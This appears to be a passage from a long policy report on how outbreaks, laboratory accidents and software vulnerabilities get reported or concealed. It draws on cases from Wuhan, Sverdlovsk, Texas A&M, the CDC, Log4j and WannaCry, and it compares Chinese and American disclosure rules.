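| Officials waited for certainty about the virus | Local governments may use the strictest measures against an unknown disease | They may prefer not to |
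| Doctors gained nothing by reporting | Rewards for first reporters | Provincial authorities decide who qualifies |

Two-hour reporting is the least new of these changes. Hospitals had the same deadline for bird flu in 2013, and *Pains and Gains from China's Experiences with Emerging Epidemics* describes a two-hour standard for emergency information from the reforms after SARS. In 2019, hospitals in Wuhan had a duty to report and a working reporting network, but local officials overrode both. The safe harbor and the ban on interference address that problem more directly than the deadline does.

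The safe harbor would probably have protected Ai's calls to her hospital's infection departments if they had led to a formal report. It is less likely to have protected Li, who warned his classmates rather than the authorities. The law also tells local governments to counter false or incomplete information about outbreaks. Yet the messages Ai and Li sent, and the leaked notices, did more to spread the alarm in December 2019 than the official network did.

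China has also tried to depend less on hospital reports. Rules from December 2025 direct disease control centers to monitor fever clinic visits, animals, online drug sales and public discussion, and the public can report suspicious illness by hotline or phone app. As with the automatic air monitors in Chinese cities, a local official would find it harder to suppress these unrelated sources than a single hospital's report. *Plan aims to strengthen disease control network* (Wang, 2026) describes a national plan to expand such surveillance by 2030.

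Yang gives a "qualified" yes to the question of whether China will handle its next new disease better than it handled the Wuhan outbreak. The laws forbid concealment, but the Communist Party still directs disease control, local governments still have authority over local health agencies, and officials can still damage their careers by reporting bad news to their superiors. He therefore expects improvement mainly in the middle and later stages of an outbreak, and thinks the first uncertain days will remain the hardest. No outbreak on the scale of Wuhan's has yet tested the new rules.

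### A faulty test and a forbidden one

Gao told the director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about the outbreak on January 3, 2020, and the CDC announced the first American case on January 21. Its scientists quickly designed a test for the virus, and the agency began shipping kits to state laboratories in early February. Many laboratories soon found that the kits gave unusable results. CDC scientists later traced the problem to contamination in one component and a design flaw in another.

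NPR reported in November 2020 that the CDC had released its coronavirus test kit even though a final quality check on February 6 had suggested that it could fail 33 percent of the time. An internal review had found this months before NPR's report. The warning was lost within a single laboratory, though no local party official had pressured the laboratory.

The failed test would have mattered less if university and commercial laboratories had been free to use their own. They could make tests, but the government had declared a public health emergency, and under the emergency rules they needed authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before using them on patients. As a result, the country depended almost entirely on a single laboratory for much of February, even though it had thousands of independent ones. The FDA relaxed the requirement on February 29.

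The CDC also restricted who could be tested. For most of February, a patient usually needed to have traveled to China or had contact with a known case. As in Wuhan, the rule made it hard to find evidence that it was wrong. In California, a seriously ill patient with no such connection waited several days for a test, which came back positive on February 26. The CDC widened its criteria the next day.

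The Seattle Flu Study, which tracked influenza in the region, already had nasal swabs from people with symptoms. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that Helen Chu, one of the study's leaders, had spent weeks asking state and federal officials for permission to test the swabs for the new coronavirus, but the officials refused. On February 25 her team began testing without permission and soon found the virus in a teenager who had not traveled recently. The researchers told the local health authorities, and regulators then told them to stop testing.

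The regulators refused because the participants had agreed only to a flu study and the laboratory lacked the certification required to give results to patients. These rules normally protect people from careless testing. But they included no exception for an emergency in which the alternative was no testing at all, and nobody involved seems to have been both able and willing to make one.

Researchers also partly misinterpreted the teenager's case at first. The virus looked so similar to the one from the first American case that they thought it had been spreading around Seattle since mid-January. Later genetic work by Worobey and colleagues suggested that it had probably arrived separately, around the beginning of February. The main finding, that the virus was spreading locally, was correct.

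Chu broke the rules and then told a newspaper what had happened. Nobody made her sign a confession, and within days the public knew about the case and the officials who had obstructed her. This is the clearest difference from Wuhan. But the researchers' freedom to speak did little to shorten the delay before the test, and it was of limited use until they had results to report.

Political leaders also tried to control the message. On February 25 Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned Americans to expect the virus to spread and disrupt their lives. President Trump played down the danger the next day, and the White House then required health officials to clear their public statements with the vice president's office. In the South China Morning Post article, several experts praised the CDC for having more autonomy than its Chinese counterpart. The CDC did have that autonomy over its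 testing criteria, but it had less freedom in what it could tell the public.

### Bird flu in dairy cattle

In early 2024, veterinarians in Texas noticed that dairy cows were eating less and producing thick, discolored milk. Some cats on the farms died. Federal scientists confirmed on March 25 that the cause was H5N1, a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it since 2003. Genetic evidence suggests that the virus entered cattle in late 2023 or early 2024 and spread for months before it was identified.

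Reporting depended on farmers, and testing was largely voluntary at first. Farmers had good reason not to test, because a positive result could stop them from moving cattle. From late April the Department of Agriculture required a test before milking cows crossed a state line, but the rule did not cover herds that stayed within a state. At about the same time, the FDA found fragments of the virus in roughly one in five samples of milk from shops. Pasteurization had made the milk safe, but the number of positive samples suggested that far more herds were infected than the few dozen farmers had reported.

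Human infections were even easier to miss. The CDC normally needs an invitation from the state and the farmer's cooperation before it can send investigators to a farm. Many dairy workers are immigrants who may fear the authorities or be unable to afford time off. When researchers tested the blood of 115 workers from infected farms in Michigan and Colorado, 8 (7 percent) had antibodies to the virus, and only half of those remembered being ill.

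These farmers faced the same choice as the mine manager in the earlier example, and no government official had to order them to keep quiet. The Department of Agriculture later began to compensate farms for lost milk, so a positive test cost them less. In December 2024 it ordered national testing of raw milk, which made detection depend much less on farmers' decisions. By January 2025 the program had found a second version of the virus, which had entered cattle separately, in Nevada. By the middle of the year the virus had reached more than 1,000 herds in 17 states.

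The federal government delayed the publication of some research. In January 2025 the new Trump administration stopped health agencies from publishing without a political appointee's approval, and the CDC's weekly scientific bulletin missed an issue for the first time in more than 60 years. One of the delayed studies, published in mid-February, had found antibodies to H5N1 in 3 of 150 cattle veterinarians, including one who worked only in states with no known infected herds. The delay was far less serious than what happened in Wuhan, since it lasted weeks and the study was published in full, but in both cases one office had to approve every disclosure.

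Since then, the greater risk has been having fewer people to notice a warning. By June 2026, as an Ebola outbreak spread in Congo, the CDC had lost as much as a third of its staff, according to WBUR's *Inside a diminished CDC as it confronts Ebola* (2026). CIDRAP's *Some CDC foreign offices shutting their doors* reports that the agency has also closed offices in Angola and South Sudan. Many states reduced their health departments' powers after COVID-19, according to Stein's *Weakened public health powers could hamper states' outbreak responses* (2026). Because the fifty states have separate powers, one decision is unlikely to disable the whole country's response, but in this case many states made similar decisions.

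### Why any government might wait

A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists immediately, even if the outbreak comes to nothing. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. The South African government complained that the bans were "akin to punishing" the country for being good at detecting variants.

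Suppose a country finds an unusual cluster of illness that has a 5 percent chance of becoming an epidemic. Reporting it will bring travel bans that cost the country $1 billion. If it stays quiet and the epidemic happens, it will lose an extra $10 billion. That is an expected loss of $500 million, so staying quiet is cheaper. If other countries would lose $200 billion in that case, their expected loss is $10 billion, and they would be better off paying the first country to report, but they usually punish it with travel bans instead.

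The calculation changes if the news is likely to get out anyway. If there is a 60 percent chance of a leak that brings the same bans, the country saves an average of only $400 million by staying silent, less than the $500 million it risks. So even a government that cares only about its own losses can do better by being honest when a leak is likely but not certain.

In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop (2019) tested whether such motives matter, using data on how promptly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found that delays were partly due to unwillingness to report, not just an inability to detect disease. Better laboratories alone would therefore not eliminate the delays.

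### Reports that bypass governments

Until 2007 the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on outbreaks, required countries to report only a few diseases, and the WHO relied heavily on official notifications. After SARS, governments agreed on a new version, IHR (2005), which now binds 196 countries. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. More importantly, the WHO can act on unofficial reports, ask the government to verify them, and expect a reply within 24 hours.

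The WHO learned about the outbreak in Wuhan through a leak. The city's health commission sent out its first confidential notice at 3:10 p.m. on December 30. By the next morning the leaked notice had spread across social media, and a Shanghai news organization confirmed it by calling the commission's public hotline. Shortly before 1 p.m. someone posted a machine translation of the story on ProMED, an American website where volunteers and specialists share early reports of disease. The WHO's headquarters in Geneva saw the post and told its China office to ask the government about it. This took less than a day from the first notice, and no step in getting the information to Geneva required the government's permission.

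The next steps were slower. The WHO made its formal request on January 1, and China, by its own timeline, began informing the organization regularly on January 3. On January 14 the WHO was still describing human transmission as limited. It can ask a government questions, but it has no power to inspect a hospital or see the raw data. ProMED depends on leaks and on journalists who can check them, and Chinese censors began deleting posts about the outbreak on December 31. The site has little money, and some of its moderators stopped work in 2023 in a dispute over its finances.

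Outbreak detection improved while these tools were developing. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan et al., 2010) examined outbreaks that the WHO had announced between 1996 and 2009. The rate at which outbreaks were discovered rose by about 7 percent a year, and the rate at which the public heard of them rose by about 6 percent. Only the Western Pacific, which includes China, had a statistically significant improvement in discovery. The study can't separate the effect of the treaty from that of the internet or better laboratories.

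Governments amended the regulations again in 2024. The changes, which took effect in September 2025, created a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency" but gave the WHO no right to inspect. The United States rejected them and left the WHO in January 2026. It can still read ProMED, but it now has a weaker claim to information that other governments share through the WHO.

### Do autocracies report less honestly?

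Kapoor, Malani, Ravi and Agrawal (2020), in *Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data*, checked reported COVID counts for signs of falsification. Real daily counts are uneven, because a laboratory may clear a backlog or close for a holiday. They found that counts from authoritarian governments stayed significantly closer to their seven-day average than counts from democracies did, as one might expect if someone had smoothed them.

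They also used Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many kinds of data. About 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. The death counts reported by authoritarian governments did not fit this pattern. Balashov, Yan and Zhu (2021) applied the law to figures from 185 countries and found that figures from countries with higher democracy scores fitted it better, but so did figures from countries that were richer or spent more on health.

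Results based on Benford's law are hard to interpret. A poor country may report unusual digits because it has few tests and doctors. A successful lockdown can also break the pattern, since the law works best when numbers grow through several orders of magnitude. Unusual digits are a reason to investigate a country's figures, but they don't show that anyone falsified them.

A more direct check is to compare reported COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths, the number above what earlier years would predict. *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic with the World Mortality Dataset* (Karlinsky and Kobak, 2021) did this for 103 countries and territories. Many had reported their deaths accurately. Russia, Nicaragua and Uzbekistan, all authoritarian, had reported far too few, and in Tajikistan excess deaths were about 100 times the official figure. However, a government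 that conceals deaths may also refuse to publish the overall mortality figures this method needs, so the governments that concealed the most may be missing from the data.

Democracies can undercount badly too. The WHO estimated that India had 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, almost ten times its official COVID-19 toll. The Indian government rejected the estimate. Many deaths in India are never medically certified, so much of the gap may come from weak records, but the government also had a political interest in the lower number. These studies concern deaths during a known pandemic, so they are much weaker evidence about whether a democracy or an autocracy will be quicker to report the first ten cases of a new disease. There are few comparable events of that kind, and there is no reliable count of the outbreaks that nobody reported.

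## Do research laboratories report their own accidents?

The people responsible for a laboratory accident are usually the first to know about it, and if they don't report it, outsiders may never find out. The doctors who saw the first COVID-19 patients in Wuhan, by contrast, had not caused the disease, so they had no mistake of their own to hide. AI developers are in much the same position as laboratory staff when a system misbehaves during testing, so laboratories are their closest precedent.

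### Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people, and the wind carried it across the southern districts. People began to fall ill two days later. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. An honest explanation would have drawn attention to a secret weapons program that a 1972 treaty prohibited.

The military did not even tell local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Doctors identified the disease by April 11. The city then put up posters about uninspected meat, burned meat at highway checkpoints and shot stray dogs. It also offered vaccination, which made sense whatever the source.

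The news reached the West within a year, and American agencies blamed the laboratory. But farm animals south of the city had died of anthrax, and when Soviet physicians presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, several of the scientists who met them found it plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

Some of those scientists eventually got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk and published the answer in *Science* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies, and the Russian government had a list of 68 people whose families it was compensating. The team also read gravestones and interviewed relatives to find out where the victims had been in early April.

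Of the 66 patients the team could place on a map, 60 had lived, worked or attended classes for military reservists in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometers south from the laboratory. The five reservists among them lived and worked elsewhere, and their daytime classes in the strip had begun on April 2. Animals had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Airport weather records archived by an American research center showed that the wind blew along this line for most of April 2 but rarely during the rest of the month.

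By then Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, had said that the KGB admitted the military was responsible. He said so in May 1992, 13 years after the accident. As recently as 1990 or 1991, officials at the laboratory had said they knew of no escape.

Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the weapons program, wrote that a worker removed a clogged air filter and left a note about it. In his account, a supervisor failed to record this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter. The account is secondhand, and its date differs from the one Meselson and colleagues worked out. If it is right, poor record-keeping kept a warning from reaching the next shift before anyone tried to hide the accident.

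### Oak Ridge

Secrecy can also prevent people from learning about the dangers of the materials they work with. During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium for the atomic bomb at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The army told workers only what they needed to know for their own tasks, and most did not know that they were helping to build a bomb.

The physicist Richard Feynman described the result in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. The army knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required and assumed that smaller amounts were safe to store. The plant's staff did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, saw how they were handling the solution and realized it would become dangerous as the uranium became more enriched.

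Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the problem. The army was reluctant to let him, so he said, on instructions from the laboratory's director, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the danger. An officer thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman believed that people could not reliably follow a long list of safety rules without knowing the reasons for them. The operators at Chernobyl later had this problem with the limit on control rods.

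Feynman told the story about 30 years later and enjoyed a good anecdote, so the details may not be exact. But the case shows that ordering the workers to report every danger would not have been enough, because they could not recognize this one.

### Beijing and Lanzhou

In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a China CDC laboratory in Beijing, less than a year after the original epidemic ended. A graduate student who had worked there fell ill on March 25. Her mother, a doctor who had looked after her, caught the disease and died on April 19. The authorities announced the first suspected case, a nurse who had treated the student, on April 22. There were nine cases, and officials quarantined hundreds of people.

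Researchers had taken material out of the high-security area because they believed a treatment had killed the virus. Neither the student nor a colleague who also fell ill was known to have worked with live virus, so their doctors had less reason to suspect SARS. Investigators later found that two other staff members had probably caught SARS in February without anyone noticing. The government closed the institute and in July punished five officials. The director of the national disease control center resigned.

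Once a hospital suspected SARS, the authorities announced this outbreak quickly, perhaps because of the disgrace of the 2003 cover-up. But the laboratory had failed to notice illness among its own staff for weeks.

A release in Lanzhou, in northwestern China, took longer to discover. Between July 24 and August 20, 2019, a state-owned factory making animal vaccines used expired disinfectant to treat its waste gas. Live Brucella bacteria, which cause a long-lasting but rarely fatal illness, drifted out of the factory. In late November, students at a nearby veterinary research institute tested positive. The authorities named the factory as the source on December 26. By then, they knew of 181 infections at the institute.

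In September 2020 officials announced 3,245 infections in the city, and by the end of November the total exceeded 10,000. Wider testing explains at least part of the increase, which means many people waited a year or more to learn they had been infected. The factory apologized and punished eight employees, and regulators withdrew its licenses to make the vaccine.

### Texas A&M

American universities can disclose their accidents without a ministry's permission, but they may prefer not to. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught Brucella while cleaning equipment after an experiment. Inspectors from the US CDC made a routine visit within weeks, but nobody yet knew of the infection. When the worker fell ill, a doctor first diagnosed flu. Tests identified Brucella in April, after she remembered the experiment. That month the university also learned that three other workers had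 signs of infection with another pathogen, which causes Q fever.

The university was required to report such incidents to the CDC immediately but did not. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, visited in November 2006 and asked whether any worker had been exposed to anything on the government's list of dangerous pathogens. Everyone in charge who knew about the incidents was at the meeting, and none of them mentioned any.

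The Sunshine Project, a small nonprofit in Austin, had been requesting the university's accident records since October. Texas law lets the public see many documents held by state institutions. In April 2007 the group obtained records of the Brucella infection, and the university finally reported it to the CDC. The records of the Q fever cases came out in June, and the CDC then suspended all the university's work with listed pathogens.

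Officials said they had thought only confirmed illnesses had to be reported, according to CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). This might explain why they did not report the Q fever cases, in which blood tests suggested infection but did not prove when or where it had happened. The CDC thought waiting for symptoms was unwise, and GAO noted that only about half of people with this infection become clinically ill. But the officials' explanation does not account for the Brucella case, because that worker had a confirmed illness.

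The university may have had another reason not to report the infection. The infected worker was not authorized to handle Brucella, and the CDC had not approved the experiment. A report would probably have led inspectors to both violations. GAO also pointed out that an institution that reports an accident may face bad publicity and lose research funding. Chinese mines have a similar reason not to report accidents, because they have to stop work when they do.

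In February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest fine for breaking these rules. It denied liability, according to HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*. The law allowed up to $500,000 per violation, and a government spokesman counted more than a dozen violations, according to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*, so the maximum fine would have been more than $6 million. By the time of the agreement, the suspension had also stopped the research for over seven months.

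### Two accidents at the CDC

The CDC had accidents of its own in 2014. In early June, staff at its bioterrorism response laboratory sent anthrax samples to less secure laboratories, believing the bacteria were dead. On June 13 a scientist noticed growth in a related sample, which meant some of the bacteria might have survived. The agency began tracing everyone who might have been at risk and announced the incident on June 19.

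CDC director Frieden told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that 81 employees had been advised to take antibiotics. Nobody fell ill, and later tests suggested that the danger had been very small, but some employees waited five days for an examination, according to *Second probe details more CDC anthrax lab problems* (Stobbe, 2014). An outside investigation also found expired disinfectant, as investigators later did in Lanzhou. The same CDC laboratory had mistakenly sent out live anthrax in 2006, but the agency had not fixed the broader safety problem.

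News of the other accident took much longer to reach Frieden. In January 2014 a CDC scientist accidentally contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with a dangerous strain, and in March the agency sent the sample to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. That laboratory noticed a problem when chickens died unexpectedly, and it told the CDC team on May 23. The team's leader confirmed the mistake but did not tell any superiors, because the virus had stayed inside secure laboratories and the rules seemed to require a report only if it escaped.

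CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) blamed poor judgment but also described the reporting rules as unclear. A second CDC team using the contaminated virus did not learn of the problem until June 23, when it asked about strange results. The agency's leaders learned of the accident on July 9, 47 days after the first team did. The 7-1-7 target that Frieden later proposed for outbreaks allows one day for reporting.

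The CDC also regulates other laboratories and could not credibly investigate itself, so the Department of Agriculture investigated both accidents. The CDC closed the two laboratories, stopped all shipments from its high-security laboratories and published its own reports, and the head of the bioterrorism laboratory resigned.

### What American laboratories have to report

The main reporting rules come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run together. It covers a government list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Anyone who discovers a theft, loss or release must report it to the program immediately and submit a written form within seven days. A "release" includes exposing a worker, even if the pathogen never leaves the building.

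The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 institutions registered to work with listed pathogens and toxins at the end of 2024. That year it received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. None of the releases made anyone ill. Only 83 of the release reports came from registered institutions. The other 190 came from unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories that discover a dangerous pathogen while testing a patient's sample. Those 190 reports accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment.

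Reports used to be much rarer. HHS and USDA, which run the program, counted only 83 reports of any kind between February 2003 and December 2006, about 21 a year. Laboratories may be having more accidents, but the Texas A&M scandal and clearer definitions have probably also made them more likely to report them. Hardly anyone uses the confidential channels that let people report a concern without going through their employer. The government has received no more than five such reports in any year since 2015, although almost 9,000 people have permission to work with listed pathogens and toxins.

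As of 2026, a laboratory's duty to report accidents still depends on what it studies and who pays for the work. Laboratories must report accidents with pathogens on a federal list, but the list excludes, for example, tuberculosis and the ordinary form of the virus that causes COVID-19. Institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health for work with engineered genetic material must report serious accidents in that work to the agency, even if the pathogen is not on the list. A private company that uses neither a listed pathogen nor federal money may have no duty to tell a biosafety agency about an accident, although workplace law requires employers to report work-related deaths and hospital admissions.

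None of the 12 federal agencies that GAO asked in 2007 was responsible for tracking all the country's high-security biological laboratories, and none knew how many there were. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to develop a strategy for tracking certain high-risk experiments done without federal money, a narrower task than collecting accident reports.

### Missing data on the origin of COVID-19

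In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization reported that it had not received much of the information it needed to evaluate every hypothesis about how the COVID-19 pandemic began, according to WHO (2025). The organization's director said China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more details about animals sold at markets in Wuhan, or information about work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports that he had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports without success. China's health ministry rejected part of the assessment and said it contained no new evidence, according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025). In a Nature comment excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's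 origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote that most peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin, but that no one could be certain without more data.

### Who found out, and how long it took

| Case | Who brought it to light | Time until someone noticed | Further time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Émigré and Western press, then Russian journalists and outside scientists | Days for the disease; unclear for the leak | 13 years for an official admission |
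| Beijing, 2004 | Hospital | About 4 weeks after the student fell ill | About a day |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | Neighboring institute | 4 months | 1 month for the cause, over 9 months for the scale |
| Texas A&M, 2006 | Nonprofit group | 2 months | 1 year |
| CDC anthrax, 2014 | The laboratory's own staff | About a week | 6 days |
| CDC bird flu, 2014 | The laboratory that received the sample | 4 months | 7 weeks |

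The longest concealment happened where the state controlled the laboratory, the medical records and the press. But Texas A&M had no such control and still kept quiet for a year. The CDC, a government agency, announced the anthrax incident within a week of noticing it, though it could hardly have kept it secret for long because it had already begun giving antibiotics to dozens of employees.

In most of these cases, someone outside the laboratory had evidence that its managers could not suppress, such as a sick patient or a contaminated sample. This may be partly because accidents that leave no such evidence are much less likely to become known. At Texas A&M the evidence was in the university's own files, and the public learned of it because a small group, which no longer exists, kept asking for them. The group could use the state's public-records law because Texas A&M is a public university,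 whereas a private company could have refused.

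## Who hears first about a software vulnerability?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, for example to steal data or take over a computer. A report that warns users about the flaw can also help attackers, whereas telling more people sooner about a laboratory accident that has infected someone usually makes everyone safer. Until users have a fix, criminals and spies may be able to do more with the report than users can, so the order in which people hear about the flaw matters as much as whether they hear at all.

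### Why the order matters

Suppose a researcher finds a serious flaw in a program that thousands of companies use, and its maker needs two weeks to write a fix. If the researcher publishes the details immediately, any attacker can use them for those two weeks against companies that can't yet fix the problem. If the researcher tells only the maker, only attackers who already know about the flaw or find it themselves can exploit it. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding it each week, the chance over two weeks is only about 2 percent.

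Secrecy becomes riskier the longer it lasts. At the same weekly rate, the chance is about 12 percent over 90 days and 65 percent over two years. A maker who expects the flaw to stay secret also has less reason to hurry. Each additional person who knows about the flaw could leak or misuse it. If 30 organizations receive the report and each has a 2 percent chance of leaking or misusing it, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one will.

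### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Researchers and software makers have argued since the 1990s about who should hear first about a vulnerability. Most now accept a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes the flaw once it is fixed or an agreed delay has passed.

The maker checks the report, then starts writing a patch. Meanwhile, the finder usually sets a deadline. Google's researchers give makers 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw, according to *Dragon tails*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022). HackerOne, a company that passes researchers' reports to makers, allows up to 180 days in its public programs. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act, because the flaw will become public with or without a patch.

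The flaw also gets a public identifier, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone knows they are discussing the same problem. Nearly 300 organizations, including many software makers, can assign these identifiers, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), another Atlantic Council study. The records then go to the National Vulnerability Database, where staff at NIST, the US standards agency, add details such as how severe the flaw is and which products it affects. Companies use the database to find out which of their systems need a patch.

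Because large companies can't install every patch at once, they also need to know which flaws are most urgent. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and since 2021 federal civilian agencies have had deadlines for fixing them. In September 2026 CISA added seven flaws, some in software that companies use to run AI systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

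American law generally doesn't require independent researchers to report the flaws they find. They can keep a flaw to themselves or sell it to a broker, who may resell it to a government. They can also get into trouble for reporting one. In 2021, Missouri's governor threatened legal action against a journalist who had warned the state that its website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers. The following year, the US Justice Department announced that it would not charge people for security research done in good faith. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it.

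### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them, so the ministry learns of a flaw almost as soon as the maker does. Cary and Del Rosso say the rule covers companies that do business in China, but Scott and colleagues found the wording unclear about foreign companies and about how serious a flaw has to be before it must be reported.

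The rules also bar researchers from exaggerating a flaw's severity or releasing code that demonstrates how to attack it. Researchers can't publish a flaw before there is a patch unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. Waiting for a patch is normal in coordinated disclosure, but under these rules a researcher can no longer set a deadline alone, which removes the main way to pressure a maker who ignores a report.

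The ministry must share the reports with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with China's national computer emergency center. The emergency center shares its own database with outside partners. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and a contractor for the Chinese military.

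The rules set out the duty to report and the first round of sharing, and published lists name the partners. Cary and Del Rosso think Chinese intelligence likely uses these particular reports to attack foreign computers, but this is an inference. Microsoft concluded in 2022, from less than a year of data, that the rules had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws.

Chinese intelligence also gets software flaws independently of the 2021 rules, through another database run by the Ministry of State Security. The 151 companies that supported this database in 2023 had to supply flaws every year. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the companies' minimum quotas added up to 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. Nobody outside the system knows how many they actually submitted.

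The industry ministry's database could also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can see new reports, they can watch for attacks on a flaw before there is a patch. American security companies often have to wait until a flaw becomes public or someone attacks one of their own customers. Cary and Del Rosso think early access could be a significant advantage for China, but they could not confirm that the companies have it. Some of the ministry's staff also help mobile app developers fix their software.

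### Alibaba and Log4j

Log4j is a free component that programs use to record their activity. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit, maintain it. On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, privately emailed them about a severe flaw in it. By December 9, he had also warned them that people were discussing the flaw online. By one estimate, one in ten digital systems was vulnerable, including servers and household devices.

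Chen had met a finder's responsibilities under coordinated disclosure. But later that month, the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. If it had reported the flaw within 48 hours, the ministry would have known almost two weeks before the public discussion began. Alibaba promised to improve its compliance.

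The ministry may have acted under the partnership contract rather than the new rules, according to a source who spoke to Scott and colleagues. It is also unclear whether the rules require researchers to report flaws in other organizations' software. Cary and Del Rosso think so, but mainly because of this case. The uncertainty could discourage reports, since a Chinese researcher can't be sure that telling only the software's maker is safe. An American government review of Log4j warned of "a chilling effect on future coordinated disclosure".

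### Did reports from China decline?

Chinese researchers used to find many of the flaws in Western software. They dominated international hacking competitions until 2018, when China barred them from competing abroad. If the 2021 rules made them stop reporting flaws to foreign software makers, software everywhere would be less safe.

Cary and Del Rosso have some evidence that this happened, but it comes from a single unnamed company. The foreign company, which was reporting flaws in its own products to the ministry, told them it had seen a significant decrease in reports from China. It also said the ministry was not sending it the flaws that other people had found in its products.

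Cary and Del Rosso also looked at a public database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as factory machinery. The Chinese emergency center published a few hundred of these flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, but only 10 in 2022. They infer that the ministry was not passing reports on to the makers, because if the center had just been waiting for patches, many of the flaws should have appeared after a delay. Researchers might also have submitted fewer flaws, or the center might have become more reluctant to publish them, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

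Scott and colleagues looked for a similar decline in the records of five Western software companies, which often credit the people who report flaws. They found no significant drop in Chinese reports to Apple, VMware or Red Hat around the dates when China drafted, published and began enforcing the rules. A fourth company, F5, had credited no Chinese organizations.

At Microsoft, however, the number of flaws credited to Chinese organizations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed low. US trade restrictions are a more likely cause than the draft reporting requirement China published that July. On June 5, the US government placed restrictions on Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company that had received 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits up to then. Its credited reports almost disappeared, while those from other Chinese companies didn't fall at the same time. Uncredited reports rose by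 a similar amount for about five months, so Microsoft may have been working through flaws Qihoo 360 had already reported, without crediting the company.

The study covers less than a year after the rules took effect, so it can't rule out a later decline. But its clearest finding is that Microsoft probably lost its most productive source of Chinese warnings because of an American trade restriction.

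### Governments that keep flaws for themselves

An intelligence agency that learns about a flaw can help the software's maker fix it or use it for spying, but a patch usually makes the flaw much less useful to spies. In 2017 the American security company Recorded Future found that the database run by China's Ministry of State Security published flaws an average of 13 days after they first appeared online, compared with 33 days for the American database. The flaws it was slow to publish were mostly severe, and Chinese hackers were using some of them at the time. Recorded Future concluded that the ministry was probably delaying publication of these flaws while it assessed whether they would be useful in attacks.

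The following year, Recorded Future reported that someone had changed the publication dates of at least 267 of these exceptions, which hid the delays. Ordinary slowness doesn't easily explain the faked dates, but the evidence that the ministry passed particular flaws to hackers is still circumstantial.

American agencies also withhold flaws. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies review serious flaws the government has found and decide whether to tell the maker or keep them for offensive use. The policy favors disclosure in most cases. In 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA) said it had historically disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it had kept.

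The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of the hacking tool that exploited it, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In May, ransomware called WannaCry used the flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA's secrecy had left Windows users exposed for years, and many of the victims had not installed the patch in the two months since its release.

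Both governments therefore have an interest in keeping some flaws unfixed. The main difference is that the US process applies to flaws the government already knows about, while China's rules require companies to report new ones to the government.

### Where the voluntary system breaks down

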